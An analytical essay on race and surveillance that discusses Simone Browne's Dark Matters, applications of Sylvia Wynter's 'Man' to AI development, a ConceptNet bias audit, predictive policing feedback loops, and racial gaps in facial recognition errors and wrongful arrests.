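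Browne calls the ledger the first government document for migration between the United States and Canada to link bodily marks explicitly to the right to travel. She treats its descriptions ("3 scars in her face", "lame of the left arm") as an early form of biometrics, the measurement of bodies to identify people. She also compares being left out of the ledger to being on a "no-sail list". Inspectors warned ships' captains of severe punishment for carrying any Black passenger not recorded in the ledger.

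A joint board of British and American officers heard owners' claims. Samuel Doson had taken his children, Peter and Elizabeth, from a house in Westchester County in 1778 and boarded a ship for Nova Scotia with them in 1783. The board gave the children to Gerrard Beekman, whose wife had received them as a gift from her father. A woman named Betty showed a Birch certificate in the name of Elizabeth Truant, but the authorities still returned her to Thomas Smith.

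For many others, the ledger served as proof of freedom that officers of both governments had recognised, and people argued to be listed in it. Browne's own chapter follows fugitives who sought inclusion, which complicates any account of records as control alone. Greene notes that the same people who had used aliases and disguises to hide from their owners later used certificates to make themselves visible to the British. They needed a record that helped them and that somebody powerful would honour, but Betty's certificate was not honoured.

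The ledger did not free everyone in it, either. Browne's introduction describes the 3,000 as former slaves who had emancipated themselves, but The National Archives note that many still belonged to British colonists and remained enslaved in Nova Scotia. The same ledger therefore recorded some passengers as free and others as colonists' property. Browne also calls it a searchable database for tracking people in the future. Archivists have since turned it into one, which Library and Archives Canada's *Carleton Papers* offers to genealogists and historians.

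### From branding to biometrics

Slave traders burned marks into captives' skin before loading them onto ships, and planters branded people to punish them and to identify them if they ran. The mark recorded ownership, and unlike a lantern or a pass, it stayed on the person permanently. Browne's third chapter begins with an 1863 photograph of Wilson Chinn, a branded man from Louisiana. It also uses the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, a planter in Jamaica, to follow the life of Coobah, a young woman enslaved there.

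Browne connects branding to modern technology through Fanon's epidermalization, the imposition of race on the body. In Fanon's best-known scene, white people's stares and a child's cry of "Look, a Negro!" fix him as an object before he can say who he is. *Digital Epidermalization* (Browne, 2010) applies this idea to machines. A scanner turns part of the body into data, and officials trust the data over the person's own account. In lectures in Tunis, Fanon had already described time sheets and identity papers as a kind of biography of the modern person, sometimes an unauthorised one, and listed insomnia, fatigue and accidents among the effects of constant monitoring at work.

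When a person enrols in a biometric system, a sensor captures an image of a fingertip, iris or face, and software reduces the image to a template, a set of points for comparison. At a later check, the system makes a new template, calculates how similar the two are, and accepts the person if the score passes a threshold. Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg (2018), in *Securing Identities*, stress that a result that looks like a yes or no is really a degree of similarity. Some people never reach the comparison because the system can't make a usable template of them, which engineers call failure to enrol.

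Browne took her evidence on these failures from the industry's literature. According to Knowt's *AMCULT Reading*, student notes on her 2010 article, she relied on a 2002 work by Nanavati, Thieme and Nanavati. They reported that fingerprint systems failed more often to enrol elderly people, manual workers with worn fingertips, and people of Asian descent, especially women. Face recognition systems failed more often to enrol very dark-skinned people, because of lighting and because manufacturers had optimised cameras for lighter skin. Browne also noted that iris scanners stored images in 256 shades of grey, so dark irises clustered at one end of the scale.

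"Prototypical whiteness" is Browne's term for biometric technology designed with light-skinned bodies as the norm. In Canadian Art's *Dark Matters* (2020), she credits the philosopher Lewis Gordon's phrase "white prototypicality". The term fits the evidence about cameras well, but it fits the fingerprint evidence less neatly, since a scanner might also fail to read the fingerprints of a seventy-year-old white bricklayer. The scanner's designers had in mind a young user who did no manual work. Browne says that race operates together with class and gender, so her account can explain the bricklayer's case, but "whiteness" then describes only part of the default.

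She also read research papers on software that sorts faces by race and gender. Lentin's *Black sousveillance against ‘prototypical whiteness’* quotes a line that Browne found in one of them, by Gao and Ai, about a gender classifier "inclined to classify Africans as males and Mongoloids as females". The vocabulary of this line supports Browne's point better than the error it appears to report, because engineers have to report errors before they can fix them. Gao and Ai wrote as if humanity came in a few fixed racial types, as the scientific racists of the nineteenth century did.

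Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg have a more serious objection. They say that claims about the "inherent whiteness" of biometrics rest mostly on laboratory studies, and that a high error rate in a laboratory does not show who gets turned away at a border. One of them spent two weeks with the staff of an automated border programme at an Asian airport, who used workarounds to get the system to work for many kinds of traveller. They direct this objection at Shoshana Magnet and Joseph Pugliese, but Browne's enrolment evidence is of the same kind and has the same weakness.

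A workaround leaves the traveller dependent on an officer's goodwill, and Browne's 2010 article describes what can happen when that goodwill is missing. In 2003 American officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport decided that the passport of Berna Cruz, a Canadian citizen, was a forgery. They asked why her name wasn't Singh and ordered her removal to India. Canadian officials later confirmed the passport was genuine. The officers, rather than a scanner, made the mistake. They appear to have trusted her appearance over her passport, and their question about her name suggests they took her for South Asian, so epidermalization is not confined to Black people.

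### At the airport

In her last chapter, Browne examines Black women's experiences when Transportation Security Administration officers in the United States decide which passengers to search further. Her cases include invasive pat-downs and hair searches, including one of the singer Solange Knowles. She coins "racial baggage" for the way race and racism weigh some travellers down. These travellers are usually humiliated and delayed, which is much less severe than being whipped or returned to slavery, but they have done nothing except travel.

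Critics like this chapter least. Greene finds it the weakest because it drops the historical method of the others. *Blinded by surveillance*, a harsher review in *Radical Philosophy*, criticizes it for relying on an episode of the cartoon *South Park* and saying little about women under surveillance today. That is a little unfair, since Browne also examines real searches. Lubbe, in *Book Review*, considers the treatment of gender one of the book's strengths and cites its account of slave ships, where crews kept women unshackled near the captain's cabin, exposed to sexual violence.

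The searches show officers using their discretion on Black women, but to show that officers search Black women more often than other passengers, Browne would need figures on everyone they searched and everyone they let through without a search.

### Hiding and looking back

Steve Mann, who designs wearable cameras, coined "sousveillance" for watching from below, as when George Holliday filmed police officers beating Rodney King. Browne's "dark sousveillance" covers the ways Black people have evaded surveillance or turned it back on those who watch. Her examples come from slavery, when people forged passes. In 1848 Ellen Craft escaped to Philadelphia by dressing as a white man and posing as her husband's owner. Berry Smith, who had been enslaved in Mississippi, remembered tying ropes across a bridge so that the slave patrol fell into the creek. Browne also includes white allies such as the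 abolitionist Theodore Parker, whose 1851 handbill warned Black Bostonians about slave catchers.

The *Radical Philosophy* reviewer thinks Browne is too easily pleased by resistance. The reviewer says she ends up celebrating style tips for confusing artificial intelligence without asking how well they work, and that she writes surprisingly little about Black Lives Matter, a movement that footage of police violence has repeatedly revived. The complaint about effectiveness is fair for the modern examples, because we know the Crafts reached Philadelphia, but nobody knows what a hairstyle achieves against a police database. Browne does recognize that filming the police helps only if the people who judge the film can see what is in it. Holliday's tape showed King raising a hand to protect himself, and some viewers took the gesture for aggression.

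Browne has since said that going unrecognised by facial recognition can be liberating. This is compatible with her criticism of cameras that fail on dark skin, because being invisible is a nuisance at a passport gate but an advantage when the police are looking for you. She also doesn't see every camera as harmful. She told Garcia-Rojas about Marie Van Brittan Brown, a Black nurse in Queens who worried about crime and slow police response. In 1969 Van Brittan Brown and her husband Albert patented a home security system with closed-circuit television.

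### Likeness, descent or necessity?

Browne can be read as claiming that old and new forms of surveillance resemble each other, that the new forms descend from the old, or that nobody can understand surveillance without understanding slavery. She calls slavery "antecedent" to present surveillance and says that branding "anticipates" modern sorting, and either word could mean that the earlier practice caused the later one or only that it came first.

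Likeness is the easiest to establish, and the book gives many examples. The Book of Negroes and a passport both tie a description of the body to permission to travel. But any state that controls movement has to identify people, so these documents will look alike whether or not the state ever had slavery. The comparison between the "no-sail list" and modern no-fly lists shows that two governments kept lists of people who could not leave. Lubbe says it helps prove that race has structured surveillance from slavery to the present, but to show that, a historian would have to find features that slavery explains and border control in general does not.

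Showing that one surveillance practice descends from another requires evidence of how it was passed on, such as a copied statute, an agency that kept its methods, or an engineer who learned from an earlier device. The lantern law can be traced this way for seventy years. The city passed it in 1713 and 1731, and in March 1784, a few months after the British left, the council of the newly independent city again required enslaved people to carry candles, now with a penalty of fifteen lashes, according to the Northeast Slavery Records Index's *Gradual Emancipation*. Browne wants to extend the line much further, to stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. She told Garcia-Rojas that the lantern laws show the legal framework for it was already in place centuries ago. In the interview, she names no later statute or court ruling connecting the two.

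Greene defends Browne with a weaker version of her claim. On his reading, she traces methods of telling groups apart and valuing their lives differently, which institutions then store and pass on, rather than a direct line of technical development from brands to facial recognition. This is more plausible, but somebody still has to show that institutions passed these methods on. Greene himself names a study that could have helped, a sustained look at the Fugitive Slave Act, which Browne mentions only briefly.

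Other historians have found firmer links to modern surveillance outside American slavery. Kwet, in *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*, describes how the British imposed fingerprinting in India and South Africa and carried experiments with it from one colony to the other. He also summarises Alfred McCoy's work on the Philippines, where American colonisers used telegraphs, typewriters and punch cards to watch the population and later brought the methods home. Maguire, in *Biopower, racialization and new security technology*, also begins his history of biometrics and race with colonial fingerprinting. A modern fingerprint scanner uses the same part of the body for the same purpose, so colonial policing seems a closer precursor than branding. That would suit Quijano's theory of coloniality better than a theory centred on American slavery. The two histories overlap, however, since colonisers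 in South Africa also used branding and passes.

Browne's most ambitious claim is that an understanding of Blackness is "integral to developing a general theory of surveillance". If "general" means all surveillance, she would have to show that slavery helps explain cases that don't involve Black people, such as China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, which Kwet's volume covers. The *Radical Philosophy* reviewer asks why she starts with American slavery and ignores Rome, where the law also made people property and allowed slaves to inform about crimes only under torture. Lentin, who is much more sympathetic to the book, also notes that it concentrates on the United States.

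Browne answers some of this in her introduction, where she says that racializing surveillance "is not the entire story of surveillance" and that she did not aim to write a comprehensive account. Her cases also extend to Jamaica, Nova Scotia and the Atlantic itself. Lentin thinks the themes apply beyond their setting and uses them in her own research on antiracism apps. Rome is still a good test. Roman slavery did not depend on colour, so it can't show how surveillance turns people into a race. But if Roman owners marked, registered and hunted their slaves in much the same way, then much of what Browne attributes to anti-Blackness belongs to slavery of any kind.

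A narrower claim is well supported, that surveillance scholars who left out slavery got part of their own theory wrong. They took from Foucault the idea that self-discipline gradually replaced public violence, but the lantern law used both. Enslaved New Yorkers had to keep their own candles burning whether or not anyone was around, and those who failed could be sent to the public whipping post.

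## How could Wynter's "Man" shape the building of an AI system?

Workman and Dancy think that Man enters AI systems through ordinary decisions developers make, such as what to build, whom their data should describe and how many mistakes to accept. They call these points of entry "inlets". They first published the analysis in 2023, in the companion volume of a computing conference. The version that other scholars cite as "Workman and Dancy 2026" is a chapter in Lim and Yu's *Inclusive Innovation in the Age of AI and Big Data* (2026), and its title has "the Biocentric Man" in place of "Man".

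How "Man" could shape an AI system depends largely on what the term means. It could mean the person developers picture as the user, someone white and middle-class. Man would then be a demographic default that a team could remove by collecting better data about everyone else. It could also mean the rule people apply when they judge who counts as fully human. Better data would not change that rule, because people would still use it to decide what to do with the data. Scholars who apply Wynter to AI use both meanings, sometimes in the same paper.

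### Six places to look

Workman and Dancy divide development into six stages, beginning with the choice of a problem. They trace the inlets at this stage to historical discrimination. They argue that racism has left Black Americans easier to exploit, and that people respond less urgently to harm done to Black Americans than to white Americans. A city or company can then start a project that will harm Black neighbourhoods, and nobody involved treats that harm as a reason to stop. Workman and Dancy cite Detroit's Project Green Light, in which shops and petrol stations install cameras that send live video to the police. Engineers who join such a project to make it more accurate do so after the city has already decided to run it.

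Workman and Dancy admit that intervening this early is unpopular. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 research papers and lists only three that recommend resisting generative AI, compared with six of the 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports it covers. Dancy is also an author of this review, so it isn't an independent check. People who study a technology for a living may be less likely than others to reject it.

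Next the team chooses a way of working and the software to manage it. Workman and Dancy object generally that the standard process does not put people first, and they cite a work on human-system integration, the practice of considering users' needs at every step of a design. The schedule matters because it determines when people outside the team can object. If the team consults the public only after finishing the software, anyone who finds a serious problem is asking the developers to throw away months of work. This is the weakest of the inlets as an argument about race, because a team building software for rich white customers might skip the consultation too.

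At the third stage, developers gather and process data. Workman and Dancy cite "Against Cleaning", an essay by Katie Rawson and Trevor Muñoz, who object to the idea that messy data contains one correct, tidy form. Cleaning means deciding which differences matter. Suppose patients at a hospital describe their own ethnicity on a form, and a programmer merges "Haitian", "Somali" and "African American" into "Black". Nobody can then use the data to check whether the hospital treats Somali patients worse than the others. This stage also includes labelling, some of which companies have sent to low-paid workers in Kenya. Workman and Dancy cite a study in *Nature Medicine* as an example of what can go wrong by the end. It found that software for reading chest X-rays was more likely to miss illness in patients from under-served groups.

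Developers then build the model and choose a measure of success for comparing versions. At the fifth stage, before release, they decide whether the model will use fixed data or an updatable database. Workman and Dancy think anti-Blackness affects this choice too, though fixed data will go out of date for everybody. The developers also check for bugs and high error rates, and use the model's accuracy and efficiency to judge whether it is ready.

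In the last stage, after release, engineers log how the model performs. If its accuracy falls, which they call drift, they train a replacement. They compare the two by running the new model in the background (shadow testing) or giving it to some of the users (A/B testing), and keep whichever performs better. A poor measure of success can therefore do damage repeatedly, because the team uses the same measure to choose the first model, approve its release and pick its replacement.

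Other researchers have found problems at most of these points without drawing on Wynter. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) uses interviews with developers to identify surface signs of deeper faults, which programmers call "smells", in requirements, data, modelling, evaluation and team practices. Developers described working from an oversimplified picture of the setting where people would use the system, and several said that teams often treated such issues as minor technical decisions.

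The interviews support Workman and Dancy's choice of stages, but they don't show that Man is what enters at those stages. Their most distinctive contribution is to include the choice of a problem as a stage, which technical accounts tend to leave out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists nine sources of bias, and the earliest arise during data collection, after the decision to build has been made.

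### One score for two groups

An example with invented numbers illustrates Workman and Dancy's worry about accuracy. Of every 100 people who will use a system, 90 belong to a majority and 10 to a minority, and the team can choose between two models.

| | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy over all 100 people | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
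| Model B | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size. Model A scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and Model B scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86. A team that chooses by this figure will release Model A, which is wrong about every member of the minority. If the team weights the two groups equally, Model B scores higher, 70 to 50.

More representative data would not help the minority here. If m is the minority's share of the population, Model A has the better overall score whenever 0.1 × (1 − m) > 0.5 × m, which means whenever the minority is smaller than one sixth. Black people make up roughly 14 per cent of the US population, so a team that tested both models on a perfectly representative sample of Americans and chose by overall score would still pick the model that failed every Black person in it.

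Equal averaging also has a drawback, because it can favor a model that makes more mistakes in total. Suppose Model A makes ten mistakes per hundred people, all about the minority, and Model B makes fourteen, nine about the majority and five about the minority. Someone who prefers Model B accepts nine new mistakes to prevent five, and has to explain why. The explanation might be that no group should bear all the errors, or that a system which never works for some people is useless to them. The smaller total might be good enough for a system that recommends films, but a decent team would release neither model if the mistakes put people in prison.

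The overall score can also hide a decline for one group. If Model B went live and its accuracy for the minority then fell from 50 per cent to zero, the overall score in the logs would drop from 86 to 81. It would drop by the same amount if accuracy for the majority slipped from 90 to about 84, so the team could not tell from the score alone which had happened.

This arithmetic can be explained without a theory of the human. The procedure favours the majority because it is larger, so in South Africa, where most people are Black, it would favour Black users. Wynter's Man describes a small share of humanity but sets the standard anyway. The example therefore shows how a demographic default can arise from a headcount. Wynter's theory would have more to explain if a system failed Black South Africans in their own country, although the developers might have built and tested it somewhere else.

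### "Black man" and "beast"

The ConceptNet audit is the most direct attempt to find Man inside a finished system. ConceptNet represents each term as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. To measure how related two terms are, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the angle is wider.

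Dancy and Saucier found large gaps between "black man" and "white man" in a network that its makers had already de-biased. "Black man" scored 0.324 for relatedness to "beast", while "white man" scored 0.031. "Black man" was also closer than "white man" to the other seven less-than-human words they tried, such as "brute" and "savage". "White man" was closer to seven of the eight words for humanity and its supposed virtues, such as "mankind" and "civilized".

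The full results are less tidy:

| Term | human | mankind | beast | creature | animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black man | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.024 |
| white man | 0.097 | 0.131 | 0.031 | −0.022 | −0.070 |
| man | 0.282 | 0.376 | 0.160 | 0.272 | 0.133 |
| black woman | −0.003 | −0.016 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.154 |
| African American | 0.095 | 0.016 | −0.057 | 0.012 | −0.053 |
| Caucasian | 0.161 | 0.026 | −0.007 | 0.077 | −0.031 |

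"Black man" was slightly closer than "white man" to the word "human". Plain "man" was almost exactly as close to "creature" as "black man" was, and much closer to "animal", so some of these words are associated with men in general. "African American" was further than "Caucasian" from "beast" and six of the other seven less-than-human words. If ConceptNet had absorbed a general association between Black people and animals, one would expect it to appear for "African American" too.

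The de-biasing may have worked on the standard ethnic labels but missed the phrase "black man", which would explain these numbers. Comparing the scores before and after the procedure would test this. Alternatively, a few strange entries may distort the result, since "black man" had only six links (and "black woman" none). ConceptNet includes many languages, and in German *der schwarze Mann*, literally "the black man", is a bogeyman who frightens children. One link of that kind among six could pull the phrase towards "beast" and "creature". Reading the six links would show whether there is one.

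So the audit shows a striking association for one phrase, but it doesn't establish a pattern across words for Black people, and it can't show how a product that uses ConceptNet would treat anyone. Dancy and Saucier make a good point that when developers remove an offensive association, they also remove evidence of what the system took from its sources. Dancy and Saucier therefore want developers to keep careful records of each change.

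### Earthquakes, grass and crime

The sociologist R. Joshua Scannell makes the much larger claim, in *Machining Coloniality and Learning Otherwise* (2026), that machine learning applied to society is a "rationalization and axiomatization of the coloniality of being". To axiomatise an idea is to turn it into formal rules from which conclusions follow automatically. Scannell thinks that priests, merchants and scientists once had to argue for a ranking of people, and that this ranking has now become a calculation.

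Scannell reads Wynter as arguing that Western thinkers have treated whiteness as order, which they can understand directly, and Blackness as chaos, which they must count and measure before they can know it. Slave traders put this division into practice by entering captives in their books as quantities and prices. Scannell draws on scholarship about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose owners claimed insurance money for captives the crew had thrown overboard. Scannell describes machine learning as also beginning with an unknown "outside" and forcing it into order.

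Scannell's main case is predictive policing software, which uses past records to estimate where crime is likely to happen next. Police departments plan patrols around these estimates. Scannell follows Luciana Parisi and Ezekiel Dixon-Román, who point out that such systems look for "crime" as the police define it and could have looked for something else, such as threats to democracy. Scannell also finds it striking that the models' designers have borrowed from research on earthquake aftershocks, hunting animals, Stone Age migration and competition between species of grass.

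The earthquake version treats each recorded crime as a tremor. Every place has a background rate of crime, and each recent crime nearby raises it by an amount that shrinks as days pass. This makes some sense for burglary, since a burglar who has succeeded in one street may well come back. The equation does not refer to race. But a patrol can produce the records that the software learns from, while predicting an aftershock does not cause one.

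Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Predictive policing software sends each day's patrol to the district with more records, and the officers record one offence a day wherever they go. After a hundred days the records show 111 offences in the first district and 10 in the second, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the first has more crime. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classifies predictive policing under this kind of feedback bias, and its remedies are to detect the loop and bring in data from outside it. A survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime would provide such data.

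Scannell's argument implies that this repair would not go far enough. A survey could correct the map of crime, but the police would still decide which offences to predict and send patrols in response. The argument is fair for drug possession, which the police mostly learn about by searching people. It is weaker for car theft, because owners report stolen cars regardless of where the police patrol.

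Scannell also thinks that nobody can hold the software to account. Crimes it prevents leave no data, and if it fails, nobody can separate its effect from everything else that changed. This is too pessimistic. A police department could randomly choose each day which districts use the software and which plan patrols as usual, then compare crimes and arrests. The chapter gives no figures for Scannell's statement that the one constant in predictive policing appears to be worse racial disparities in enforcement, but the same trial could test it.

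The historical part of the argument rests largely on a resemblance between slave traders and software, which both count people. But Dancy and Saucier also quantify people when they use a table of cosines as evidence of anti-Blackness in ConceptNet. Scannell sees this difficulty and does not condemn mathematics itself. The chapter distinguishes what machines might be able to think, which could be quite alien to Western ideas, from what institutions currently use them for, and Scannell ends it hoping for other uses. Given that distinction, the trouble with predictive policing comes mainly from police departments and their history, and the borrowed equations matter less than Scannell suggests, although they may help a department present its choices as natural facts.

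### What better data could change

Scannell treats Man as a rule. In Scannell's account, there is no agreed figure of "the human" for a machine to learn, so a team could not correct the machine's picture of the human by adding the people it had left out. Dancy and Saucier also treat Man as a rule, since they think people define the human by contrast with Blackness. They doubt that hiring more Black developers would be enough, and compare it with hiring more Black police officers, which has not ended anti-Black conduct by the police. They also ask designers whether a system needs anti-Blackness to function at all. Their ConceptNet audit fits this view awkwardly, because adding a few hundred links for "black man" might change the scores.

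Workman and Dancy use both readings. They treat Man as a default that developers can replace piece by piece when they write of "the default catering to the biocentric Man" and welcome separate fixes for separate inlets. They treat Man as a rule about whose suffering matters when they call for a "foundational reconstruction", or say that people tolerate harmful technology so long as Black people bear the harm. Their six stages are more useful if the reader keeps these two readings separate. Better data could help with the X-ray software, but improving a city's cameras will not make indifferent officials care about what the cameras do to a neighbourhood.

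Other recent writers mostly treat Man as a rule. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) uses Wynter's term "descriptive statement" for a definition that determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. In *AI, digitalization, and the emergence of man3*, Wang and Baker think the rule is changing. They describe a new figure, "man3", whose intelligence consists of digits and of supposedly universal emotions that software can measure. A pupil whose face did not show interest in the expected way could fall short of this standard, even though skin colour is not part of it.

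Engineers also have reasons to doubt that better data is a simple fix for bias. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants' résumés and trained it on ten years of the company's own hiring records. Removing gendered terms did not end the tool's bias, because the model found other clues to gender. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the data was accurate. A more careful record of whom Amazon had hired would have produced the same bias, so the company needed a different idea of a good applicant.

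Even where the data is at fault, nobody has a reliable way to repair it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, researchers can measure bias in a finished model but can't yet predict which changes to the training data would produce the behaviour they want. They have to change the data, train the model and test the result. This doesn't refute the view that Man is a demographic default, but it means that working out what "better data" would be still takes research.

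Some design rules also fall between a data problem and a rule about humanity. In the accuracy example, the ranking of the two models reversed because the team changed how it averaged, while the models and the 100 people stayed the same. Amazon's idea of a good applicant was a similar choice. More data will not fix such rules, but a team can rewrite them quickly, without first changing an idea of humanity that Western thought has held for five centuries.

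Wynter's theory would help explain why a team did not rewrite them. Researchers could look for this by showing developers a model with the accuracy of Model A and asking whether they would release it. Some developers would read that all the failures affected Black users, and others that they all affected an equally large group of white users. If developers said they would release the model only when it failed Black users, missing data could not be the reason, because both groups of developers would have seen the same numbers.

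## Would more accurate facial recognition reduce the harm to Black people?

More accurate software would reduce one kind of harm, the arrest or questioning of innocent people it has misidentified. Many systems still make this mistake more often with Black faces than with white ones. But better software would not limit how often the police scan Black people or whose photographs they keep, and it might encourage them to do more of both.

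### How software matches faces

Like other biometric systems, face recognition software scores how similar two templates are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Patrick Grother, who tests such software at NIST, the US standards institute, points out in *Face Recognition* (2026) that the system's owner sets that threshold. Raising it produces fewer false matches, in which two different people score above the threshold, but more missed matches, in which two photographs of the same person score below it.

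When a phone uses facial recognition to unlock, it makes a single comparison, and if it misses the match, the owner tries again. Police investigators usually search a database instead, comparing one photograph with everyone in it. A false match in that search puts an innocent person on a list for further scrutiny, as NIST explained in 2019 when it published its first large study of demographic differences in facial recognition.

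Large databases also multiply small error rates. In an example of Grother's, a casino compares its visitors with photographs of 500 known cheats, using a threshold that lets through one false match in a million comparisons. Each honest visitor has a 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000, chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors produce about five false alerts a day. With 19 million photographs, the same error rate would produce an average of 19 false matches for every search. (Some algorithms keep the number roughly constant as the database grows.)

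In many investigations the police set no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight with the highest scores, however low those scores are. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and a better algorithm may only find closer lookalikes. An officer then has to rule them out by eye, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grother reports that algorithms now compare unfamiliar faces far better than people do, especially people who are tired, untrained or looking at faces from a group they don't know well.

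### What the tests have found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of racial error in this field, tested how well commercial software could tell from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman, which is a different task from facial recognition. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one existing test set and 86 per cent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives each group's error rate.

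| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall accuracy of the three products, between 88 and 94 per cent, hid these gaps. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the result, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin colours. They found the same pattern, and every face that Microsoft's product misclassified in that group belonged to a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, since the training data might also have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

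The 2017 products are outdated, and mistaking a woman for a man does not put her on a list of suspects. In 2019, NIST tested face matching, using 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. It found much larger gaps between groups in false matches than in missed matches, across many but not all of the algorithms. In database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to get a false match, according to the trade publication ID Tech.

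Missed matches and false matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, such as when a camera underexposes dark skin. Browne had this problem in mind when she wrote of prototypical whiteness. False matches occur even in excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives unrelated people from one group higher similarity scores than unrelated people from another. This can happen when the training data includes too few faces from the higher-scoring group.

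The gaps remain. In June 2026 Grother showed results for one algorithm that compared men aged 20 to 35 at the same threshold. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, roughly fifteen times as often. For two men born in Vietnam the figure was about 1 in 1,600. Grother also showed a database search in which 1 in 16 East Asian women got a false match. Several groups therefore face high false match rates, and a theory about anti-Blackness in particular would have to explain why the rate for young Vietnamese men is almost as high as the rate for young Ghanaian men.

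*The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology think tank ITIF, stresses that NIST found no detectable gap in false matches between demographic groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* adds that one group's false match rate can be more than a hundred times another's while the absolute difference stays below one percentage point. Such a small difference is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, but less so in a database search, where the software makes millions of comparisons.

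### A biased setting that British police wanted to keep

British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. If the right person was in the database, the software found them more than 99 per cent of the time.

The racial gap appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. At a lower setting, these searches returned a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people, 5.5 per cent for Black people and 9.9 per cent for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In 1,000 such searches, the police would get about 99 false leads for Black women and probably none or one for white people.

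The threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match, can matter as much as the choice of software. London's police use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. ID Tech reported that the National Physical Laboratory tested this system in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the settings the police used. At lower thresholds, the system was biased against Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

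Police forces successfully opposed a more accurate version of facial recognition for the national database, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents showing that people inside the system had known of the bias for more than a year. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not been told. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and the police.

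The episode shows that these police forces would accept more false matches to get more names, although they could have known who would bear most of the errors. It doesn't prove that they cared less about Black people, because any police force wants more leads. The government has since bought a new algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

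### The wrongful arrests

US police don't have to report their facial recognition searches nationally, so the harm is known mainly from lawsuits and news reports. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the victims, list 14 people whom US police arrested after a false match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the count at 15 by June 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a case in Kentucky, which is not among the states the ACLU names, so the total is at least 16. Using stricter criteria, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine cases as of March 2026.

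In the cases below, the police also missed or ignored evidence that should have stopped them.

| Person | Arrest | Evidence the police missed or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | DNA and fingerprint tests, still under way, that would have pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | His full sleeves of tattoos, unlike the suspect |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021, on Maryland warrants | Social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma |
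| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, November 2022, on a Louisiana warrant | Whether he could have been in Louisiana at the time |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant and the suspect was not |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | He lived 300 miles away, and the suspect was a regular at the restaurant |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024, in a Kentucky case | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
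| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025, on a North Dakota warrant | Whether she could have been in North Dakota at the time |

Yu and Wessler also list Robert Williams (Detroit, January 2020), Christopher Gatlin (St Louis, August 2021), Alonzo Sawyer (Maryland, March 2022), Jason Killinger (Reno, September 2023), Javier Lorenzano-Nunez (Phoenix, October 2024) and Beau Burgess (Orlando, August 2025), but do not describe what else went wrong in each investigation.

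A false match can taint the evidence meant to check it. Police often put the matched person's photo in a line-up with photos of people chosen more or less at random. That person stands out because the software selected them for their resemblance to the culprit, and the witness sincerely identifies them. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, an officer just compared the two photographs and concluded that they showed the same person.

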